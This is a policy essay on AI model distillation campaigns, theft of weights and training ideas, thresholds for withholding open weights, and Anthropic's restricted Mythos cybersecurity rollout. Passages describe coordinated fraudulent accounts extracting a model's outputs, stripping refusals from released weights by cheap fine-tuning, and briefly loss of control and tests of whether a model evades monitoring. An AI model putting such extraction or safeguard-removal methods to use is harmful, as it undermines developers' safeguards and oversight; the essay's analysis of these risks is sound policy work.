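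In this way the student can learn how the teacher lays out a proof, when it checks its own work, and how it uses tools in a long programming task. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student can learn from that too, which is why companies now hide much of it. The student learns only from what the developer asked about. The developer does not get the teacher's weights, the code and data that produced them, or the chips to run a large model. The developer also needs a capable student to start with, because a weak one will copy the form of a good answer without being able to work out the next one itself.

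The volumes that American companies have reported are consistent with this supporting role. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models between 22 April and 5 June 2026. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), the total would be about 58 billion tokens. That is less than one per cent of the more than ten trillion used to pre-train a large model, so the answers could not replace pre-training, but they would be an enormous supply for post-training.

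Distillation may also explain some of K3's weakness at hacking, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. American models refuse many hacking requests, so a company that collected their answers would get few good examples. On Moonshot's own coding benchmark, which includes some security tasks, Fable 5 fell back or refused on 14 of 80 tasks. K3's poor hacking results are weak evidence of distillation, however, because a company that had put little effort into training its model to hack would get the same results. Anthropic told lawmakers that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies reach the hacking ability of Mythos Preview.

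### The accusations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later accused Alibaba of what it called the largest known attack of this kind, involving more than 25,000 accounts over 45 days. Those accounts averaged no more than 26 exchanges each per day, about as many as an active human user might have. Each account could have looked normal on its own, so a company has to notice that thousands of them are acting together.

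After K3 appeared, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The administration hinted at sanctions, and American technology companies responded with an open letter defending open models. According to Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been on sale for 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, so Fable 5's answers could have shaped at most the last stage of K3's training. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for much longer.

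On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said these companies had been extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also described resellers, called transfer stations, that pass on requests from places where the American companies do not offer service. They advised American companies to watch for unusual patterns of use, share their findings with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If a company's suspicions were wrong, altering its answers would give paying customers a worse service.

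China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the charges had no basis in evidence or law. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

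The two sides agree that distillation itself is normal. *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies* (gHale, 2026) reports that the American agencies call it legitimate and useful, and Anthropic says developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The two sides disagree about whether a company may use false accounts to distil a competitor's model without permission. American companies mostly complain that this breaks their terms of use. RedMonk explains that it is legally unclear whether copyright protects a model at all.

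The counts, if accurate, measure how much text the Chinese companies collected, but not how much that text improved their models. We would need to know the improvement to judge how far behind K3 would have been without the text.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

RAND's July report extends its work on weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and found 44 ways of stealing such ideas, six of them new since the report on weights. The new ones include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of an employee in conversation, and approaching former employees.

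Training methods are harder to keep secret than weights, mainly because they are so much smaller. A limit on outgoing data could make the theft of a file like K3's take months. But a page of notes describing a new training method takes up about four kilobytes, so it could be sent out in a fraction of a second, or someone could memorize it. The most valuable ideas aren't especially large either. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough that someone could have given it away in an overheard phone call.

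Ideas also end up in code, documents, chat messages and slides, because researchers need them to do their work. The product itself reveals some of them. Once a company sells a model that visibly reasons before it answers, every competitor knows that the approach works and can try to reproduce it.

As the main defence, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up ideas so that few people know a whole method. This is a small burden at the lower levels of protection, but keeping ideas from the most capable states could mean isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and whom researchers may talk to. These measures would slow research more than guarding weights does, because they would restrict everyone who has ideas, not just those who handle the weights. The RAND team accepts that a company might reasonably guard its weights against states and its ideas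 only against ordinary professional criminals, and does not argue that companies should protect every idea.

Stolen ideas are useful to different people than stolen weights are. A thief can use stolen weights at once, but gets only that one model. A better training method can improve every model the thief builds from then on, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to build them. Moonshot could therefore do a great deal with such a method, while a terrorist group could do almost nothing with it except sell it.

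### What perfect protection of one company's weights would achieve

If one frontier company made its weights impossible to steal, it would stay in control of its model, and rivals would have to pay for their own training. The company would keep its lead over the best open-weight models, which by most of these estimates is two to seven months from the day it starts selling a model. The lead could last longer if the company used the model only internally, since outsiders could not distil a model they couldn't access. The delay may also be longer for the most dangerous skills than for general ability, as suggested by the fact that K3 did not take over any target on ExploitBench.

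Protecting a model's weights would not stop anyone from training a similar model. As far as anyone knows, K3 would have come out on the same day even if every American company's weights had been perfectly secure. Protecting the weights also would not stop customers from collecting the model's answers, unless the company stopped selling access and gave up the revenue that pays for its research. And a thief could steal from a competitor with weaker security whose model was only a little worse.

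It also would not affect abilities that open-weight models already have. Mozilla publishes the source code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive the updates. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

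## Attempts to define the threshold at which weights should be withheld

Nobody can take back published weights, so a developer or government that wants to keep dangerous models private has to recognise them before release. Some people would set the threshold by how much computation was used to train the model. Others would test what the model can do, or weigh its abilities against society's defences. Whichever threshold they choose, developers must be able to measure it before release, and it must separate dangerous models from harmless ones even as training methods improve.

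### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls on sensitive technology, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mainly limited exports of AI chips, but it also required a licence to send certain weights to a broad set of countries. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, this requirement applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). It also applied to some models that foreign companies had trained on chips made with American technology. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send their weights abroad without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

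A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. A common rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters active on each token, times the number of training tokens. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. K3 therefore probably fell well short of the threshold, although it came close to the best American models on many tests.

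BIS used compute as a proxy for danger. The preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warns that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. One of its examples is a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. But such a specialised model can be far smaller than a general one, and could be dangerous in its field even if training it took a small fraction of 10²⁶ operations.

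The rule also did not stop companies from publishing their weights, however much computing had gone into them. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the exemption for any model that counts as "published" under export law, meaning that the public can get it and share it freely. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented this freedom as a feature of the rule. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a bank abroad, but not to post them online for anyone to download.

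Requiring a licence for a file that anyone can already download would protect nothing, and BIS judged that the benefits of publishing weights "currently outweigh" the risks. But this reasoning applies best to models that are already public. For a new model, the dangerous step is the first publication, and the rule let the developer decide whether to take it.

Under a second exemption, a closed model needed no licence if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if its training had used more than 10²⁶ operations. If the best open models trail the best closed models by a few months, as they have recently, most closed models would become exempt within months of release.

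To apply this exemption, a regulator would have had to decide which of two models was more powerful, and a count of operations can't settle that. Kimi K3, for example, beat Claude Opus 4.8 at coding but lost to it on hard academic questions. The regulator would have exempted Opus 4.8 if it compared the models on coding, but kept the licence requirement if it compared them on academic knowledge.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) dealt with theft more directly in its security conditions for data centres abroad that held controlled weights. These data centres had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, and to limit the data leaving through every interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the data centre had to restrict that interface to a narrow, well-defined API. For a file the size of K3's, this would apply to any connection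 that could carry more than about 8.5 gigabytes a day. The conditions followed the same reasoning as RAND's, and relied on a guess about how dangerous a model was only to decide which models to cover.

Data centres approved under the rule could also fine-tune a controlled model, using up to 25 per cent of the operations used in its original training. That limit would stop someone from building a much larger model on top of the old one, but not from removing a model's refusals, which takes a tiny fraction of that computing.

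BIS never enforced the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the official in charge of BIS told staff not to enforce it in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that BIS promised a replacement. Because no company ever had to apply for a licence under the rule, there is little evidence of how well the compute threshold would have worked.

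The US government later restricted particular models instead. In June 2026 it put export controls on Anthropic's advanced models, according to OECD's *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. A government that restricts models one at a time doesn't need a general threshold, but it has to know what each model can do before the developer releases it, which it learns only if the developer or an outside tester reports it.

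### Models that fall below the line

By the end of 2026, the 10²⁶ threshold no longer marked the frontier. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, many of them considerably fewer. Some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier. The figures include the later stages of training as well as pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post about the disclosure. A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have been exceptions that used more, in which case the threshold might still have covered them.

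Better training methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that this amount falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model as good as one that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take only about 3 × 10²⁴ by December 2026. A fixed compute threshold therefore allows the release of more capable models each year.

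Anthropic has responded by proposing a lower threshold. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported a California safety law, and that since June it had proposed 10²⁵ for models from large developers. He thinks the change would affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. If he is right, the proposal goes against Anthropic's narrow interest, which makes it somewhat more credible.

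At sixfold a year, though, a threshold ten times lower offsets only about 15 months of progress. A lower threshold also covers more models that pose no special danger. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, and as computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies will pass that figure with models well behind the frontier. McCandlish accepts that compute alone is not enough, and wants regulators to consider a model's abilities and how fast AI is speeding up research.

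### China's draft export list

In October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or API. The Commerce Ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies until a final list takes effect.

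Like the American rule, the draft restricts technology that is still secret. It exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, so it would not apply to K3. But it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a company might still need permission to publish its next model, whereas the American rule required none. If the final list keeps this wording, the Chinese government would have a say before a model's weights are released, while they can still be withheld. It is unclear how the government would judge a model, since a list of technologies doesn't measure how dangerous any particular model is.

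NTIA, a US agency, had earlier recommended that the government collect evidence about open models and compare it with thresholds for each risk. That would tie restrictions to danger more closely than a count of operations does, but NTIA left the government to work out the thresholds. Zhang notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States describe restricting the release of frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards, yet have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

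### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Developers have mostly set their own thresholds. Many large companies have safety policies that set out levels of dangerous ability and what the company will do if a model reaches one. A company that hosts its model can test it with refusals and monitoring in place, since customers will use it that way. If the company releases the weights, it has to consider what the model could do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm.

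Before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a leading closed model from OpenAI, and with open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

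Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the level it calls High for both kinds of danger. But on the test of practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of o3, and Zhang adds that the best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

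This test is a much better guide to danger than a count of operations, because it measures the abilities people worry about as they might be after an attacker has modified the model. OpenAI also has more skill and computing power than most attackers, so if its staff couldn't make the model dangerous, a small criminal group probably couldn't either. The developer can run the test before publishing anything.

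But test scores are an imperfect measure of how much a model would help in a real attack. A model that answers questions about laboratory work as well as an expert may give little help to someone who lacks equipment, materials and practice. Tests can also understate the risk if the questions leave out a kind of help that would matter. And OpenAI's staff had limited time to find the worst case, while people who download the weights can keep trying for years, with methods developed after August 2025.

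The comparison with other open models raises a different problem, because it made OpenAI's decision depend partly on what other companies had chosen to publish, whether or not they had run such tests themselves. R1-0528 and Kimi K2 could already do about as much as OpenAI's model, and this counted in favour of release. If one company releases a model carelessly, later assessments can favour release too, even when they are done with care.

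### Green, yellow and red zones

In November 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It is written for developers who publish weights, and Z.AI is one of them. The framework estimates the danger of a release from four things:

- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what supervision people will use the model
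- the threat source, meaning who or what might cause harm with it, including accidents and the model's own faults
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards and fine-tuned it
- societal resilience, meaning how well society can withstand or recover from the harm

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Society's resilience can rise or fall, so the same model could be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next if hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers had improved their defences in the meantime.

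The framework argues that a developer should set a lower threshold for open weights than for a hosted model, because a hosting company can exclude some users, while anyone can download published weights. It divides the people who would gain access into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of the original developer. Once one professional team strips the model's safeguards and posts the result, ordinary users can download it without being able to change the model themselves. So even if a safeguard is difficult or expensive to remove, which seems reassuring, it may have to be removed only once.

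The developer then assigns the model to a zone:

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for modified versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation, and watches for problems |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Releases in stages, or limits access to vetted researchers or approved users |
| Red | Risk is unacceptable | Suspends or postpones release and reassesses the model |

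Z.AI's release of its own GLM-5.3 illustrates the yellow zone's options. Citing the danger of misuse, the company first gave vetted security partners access to evaluate the model under controlled conditions, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Epoch AI found that the model could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. The evaluations weren't necessarily careless, since the benefits to defenders may have justified publication, but the case shows that a model with this capability can still end up with public weights after a staged release.

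The framework comes closest of these proposals to describing danger, because it covers defences as well as abilities, but it is also the hardest to measure beforehand. A developer can score a model's skill at hacking, but nobody has a scale for how well society would cope with many more hackers. The framework relies on an overall judgement rather than a formula, and it acknowledges that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. Two companies could therefore apply it honestly and choose different zones, and a company that builds its reputation on publishing weights has an incentive to choose green.

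Under the framework, developers should retest a model after any important change to its data, training or tools, and periodically review whether many small increases in risk have added up. But if a model moves into the red zone after publication, the developer can no longer withhold it, and the framework can only recommend that platforms, defenders and other companies try to limit the damage.

The new framework's list of risks that publication makes worse also leaves out loss of control, in which an AI acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. Its stated reason is that there is no substantial evidence that open weights increase this risk. The general red lines it borrows from an earlier framework do cover loss of control, so a developer could still keep a model private because of that danger. But a developer following the new framework would not treat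 publication as adding to it.

That omission is hard to justify for very capable models, because nobody can shut down every copy of a published model that starts behaving dangerously. Open weights do help outside researchers find the faults that might lead to loss of control, and the framework says it will add the risk if evidence appears. But that evidence might appear only after a dangerous model is already public, and publication can't be reversed, so it seems better to include the risk before then.

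### Tests that miss abilities

Every threshold based on ability depends on showing that a model can't do something, which is harder than showing that it can. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A model may fail a test only because the testers gave it poor instructions or stopped too soon.

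According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model completed a simulated network attack of the kind K3 faced until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. If they had stopped at 10 million, they would have concluded that no model could complete the attack. A token limit also cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the most like a real operation.

Other tests have become too easy. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, rates models by how long a skilled human would need for the tasks they complete half the time. To find a model's upper limit, it needs some tasks that the model can't do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a range of uncertainty from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. This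 matters for thresholds because, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) explains, developers had been using low scores on difficult tests as evidence that their models were below dangerous levels, and they lose that evidence when the scores are high.

METR has since added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), published in November, it found that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, a figure that was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the gap between 5 and 66 hours is more than a year of progress. Someone who had set the threshold at 20 hours could not have told whether Opus 4.6 was safely below or far above it.

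Anthropic had the same difficulty with biological and other weapons. Zhang reports that, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 might help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic warned that clearly ruling out the next level of danger might soon be difficult or impossible. It still offered the model as a hosted service, where it could watch for misuse and respond. The same uncertainty would have been a much stronger reason to wait if Anthropic had been deciding whether to publish the weights.

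A correct test result can also go out of date. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and Özcan and colleagues describe how a major update within months brought it back close to the best closed models. DeepSeek made that update itself, but anyone with the weights can train them further, connect the model to better tools or give it more time to work on a problem. Under the framework, developers should test again after every important change, but they usually won't know about the changes other people make to published weights.

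### General ability without one dangerous skill

The thresholds in company policies mostly concern particular dangers, such as biological weapons or hacking. A model that can do most intellectual work may not fit this scheme. It might be good, but not exceptional, at programming, planning, persuasion and reading scientific papers, so that no single test score would cause alarm. Yet thousands of copies working together might let a small group run a fraud, an intelligence agency or a research programme that no small group could have run before. A developer can't remove this danger by leaving a topic out of the training data, because customers pay for the same abilities that make the model dangerous.

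Some researchers have looked for a single measure of general ability. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pre-training loss in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss means a better model. On OpenAI's own test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models with a loss below 0.8 showed much greater abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits and not go below each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

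Those loss limits would govern training more than publication, but a developer could also use one to decide which weights to keep private. Unlike a compute threshold, it would still catch models that improved through better training methods, because those methods lower the loss. Pachocki acknowledges, however, that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer could therefore measure a new model's loss precisely and still not know whether the model was dangerous.

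Kaplan agreed that loss was a useful research tool but objected to relying on it as a limit. Much of a model's ability now comes from later training, which the loss doesn't measure. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the comparison he made between loss and Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
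| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was considerably more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers would find ways to meet a limit on loss without making their models less capable, for example by relying more on later training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* adds that companies split text into tokens differently and test on different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. A METR employee he quotes still considered loss a much better measure than compute alone.

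The ability index avoids these faults, but it has no natural danger point either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. An improvement from 140 to 145 may be trivial, or it may let a model finish a task nobody could automate before. Kaplan would combine such an index with outside auditors working inside the company, a delay before a new model helps build its successor, and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

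### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, perhaps the most important general ability. On 10 November 2026, the company disclosed in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met this threshold. It said it had based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects the speed-up.

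Five days earlier, METR had published an estimate based on internal data from Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the difference. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She and Anthropic agreed that the threshold applied but disagreed about whether the speed-up had already happened.

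It makes sense to act on a forecast of this danger, because a company that waits until it has measured a large speed-up may already have a much stronger model. A thief who stole the weights then could use them to catch up quickly. Publication calls for even more foresight, because a company that withholds its weights on a mistaken forecast can still release them later.

Forecasts are also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic removed from the published report some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk, because they might help other developers make faster progress. This may well have been the right decision, but it means the public can't tell whether Anthropic was too late in declaring that the threshold had been met. Given the same evidence, a company that expected slower progress could have carried on without declaring anything.

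### Thresholds that depend on other models

The Diffusion Rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models already available, and the framework adjusts how much testing a model gets based on how far it is from the closed frontier. Each ties the decision to what other developers have done. This is reasonable, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally good substitute can already be downloaded.

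A relative threshold can rise without limit. If the best open-weight model could already give substantial help with a biological weapon, every later model with the same ability could pass a test of marginal risk. Preventing the first such release would require an absolute standard, such as the framework's red lines, and the developer of that model may be the least willing to apply one. How much a delay achieves depends on how quickly others could supply a substitute, which no test of the model itself can measure.

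### A rough line with a safety margin

A threshold is still worth having despite these difficulties, because a developer without one still has to decide whether to publish, and will do so by guesswork or commercial convenience. A developer that withholds a harmless model can publish it later, losing only the benefit in the meantime, but it can't undo the harm from publishing a dangerous one.

Suppose *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous, *D* is the harm that withholding it would prevent if it is, and *B* is the benefit that would be lost by withholding a harmless model. Withholding is better on average if *pD* > (1 − *p*)*B*, that is, if *p* > *B* / (*B* + *D*). If the harm would be $50 billion and the lost benefit $1 billion (both invented figures), withholding is better once the chance of danger exceeds about 2 per cent. A developer that can't get its estimate of that chance below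 2 per cent therefore has reason to withhold the model, even if it doesn't know that the model is dangerous. The tests of Opus 4.6 suggest that developers may often be unable to get the estimate that low.

The same reasoning favours setting the line below the point where danger begins. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on some test, fine-tuning after release could add eight points, and measurements typically miss the true score by about five. A developer that released only models scoring below 42 would leave eight points for fine-tuning and ten for error. If the errors are normally distributed, a model that fine-tuning could bring to exactly 60 would score below 42, and so be released, only about 2 per cent of the time. The developer would have to widen the margin to account for Lewis's objection, because eight points near the top of a test may mean much more than eight in the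 middle.

Wide margins keep harmless models from hospitals, researchers and small companies, and they strengthen the firms that sell hosted access, some of which would help to write the rules. The case for withholding a model is also weaker if others will soon publish an equivalent. If withholding it would prevent only a tenth of the $50 billion in harm, because a substitute would arrive before most of the harm happened, the chance of danger would have to exceed about 17 per cent to justify withholding it.

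A compute threshold could still be useful as a simple first filter. Regulators could use a low threshold, such as 10²⁵ operations, to decide which developers must run worst-case tests before publishing, rather than which weights stay private. Specialised biology models would have a much lower threshold. A developer whose harmless model exceeded the threshold would lose some weeks to testing. Regulators would have to lower the threshold regularly as training became more efficient. Someone other than the developer would have to check the test results, because a company that wants to publish is poorly placed to judge how much doubt is acceptable.

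## Claude Mythos: restricted access first, wider access later

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a model as capable. Nine weeks later it offered a newer version to everyone, with safeguards.

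Part of the plan was already public by then. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a draft of the announcement had leaked through human error and a badly configured publishing system. The weights stayed secret, but the leak was awkward for a company asking people to trust its precautions.

### What Mythos Preview could do

According to Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had within a few weeks found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.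 The programmer Simon Willison looked up the OpenBSD fix and found that the surrounding code was indeed 27 years old.

An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the owner doesn't want. Anthropic had asked its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, a standard test of exploiting real flaws, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent.

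Britain's AISI independently tested Mythos Preview on the 32-step simulated network attack that was later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic had not trained the model to hack. The skill came with its general training in programming, reasoning and working alone, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Because Anthropic couldn't withhold that skill separately, it had to withhold the whole general-purpose model, which many customers would have wanted for ordinary programming, at least until it had safeguards that could separate that use from hacking.

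The same article compares the launch with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and says it has elements of a publicity stunt, but that the caution may be justified. The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project a fantastic PR move and denying that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

Anthropic partly agrees with him. It acknowledges that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but thinks they miss the subtlest ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. The Firefox experiment and AISI's tests support the claim about exploiting, which is the ability that matters most in deciding whether to give everyone access. Anthropic did stand to gain from the publicity, which is a good reason to rely more on AISI's figures than on the company's, but not a reason to dismiss the danger.

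### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic named twelve launch partners, including itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access to scan their own software and open-source projects. They could use the model for defensive work such as searching code, testing finished programs and staging trial attacks on their own systems.

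Partners used the model through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and nobody received the weights. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which it would charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source foundations and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

Several of the chosen companies sell cloud or security services, and smaller competitors without access had to protect their products with weaker models. Anthropic asked partners to share what they learned, but only as far as they were able. It defends its choice by arguing that these companies' software runs on so many machines that repairing it also protects people outside the project. That is true, but early access also gives the companies a commercial advantage. If Microsoft repairs Windows a month before a small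 rival repairs its own product, Windows users are safer and Microsoft has a selling point.

Small defenders got less access. On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these organisations, a single attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. If 200,000 need them, Anthropic had admitted about one in a thousand.

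Organizations without access had to wait for their software suppliers to release patches, or use Claude Security, a product that scanned code with Anthropic's public models. Admitting everyone at once would have defeated the purpose of restricting access, since a criminal can set up a small security firm to get in. But a hospital's technical staff are unlikely to misuse the model, and they were shut out because Anthropic had no quick way to check them.

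At first Anthropic alone decided whom to trust with access. It suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually take over this kind of project. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, wrote that he could live with the restriction and considered the extra time a reasonable trade. A customer Anthropic turned down might disagree, and the launch statement mentions no way to appeal.

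### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, according to the company's update, also headed *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

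Anthropic itself had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

Confirming a flaw doesn't protect users until someone reports it to the maintainers, the maintainers write and publish a repair, and the users install it. The figures below show progress at the first stages. They come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), copied from Anthropic in May, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), compiled about five months into the project.

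| Open-source flaws | 22 May | About five months in |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,545 |
| Repaired | 97 | 202 or 421 |

The last row has two figures because Anthropic's summary page listed 421 repairs, while its detailed ledger listed only 202. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, suspects that an AI helped compile the ledger and that people didn't check it enough. Even the higher figure is only 1.6 per cent of what the model had flagged.

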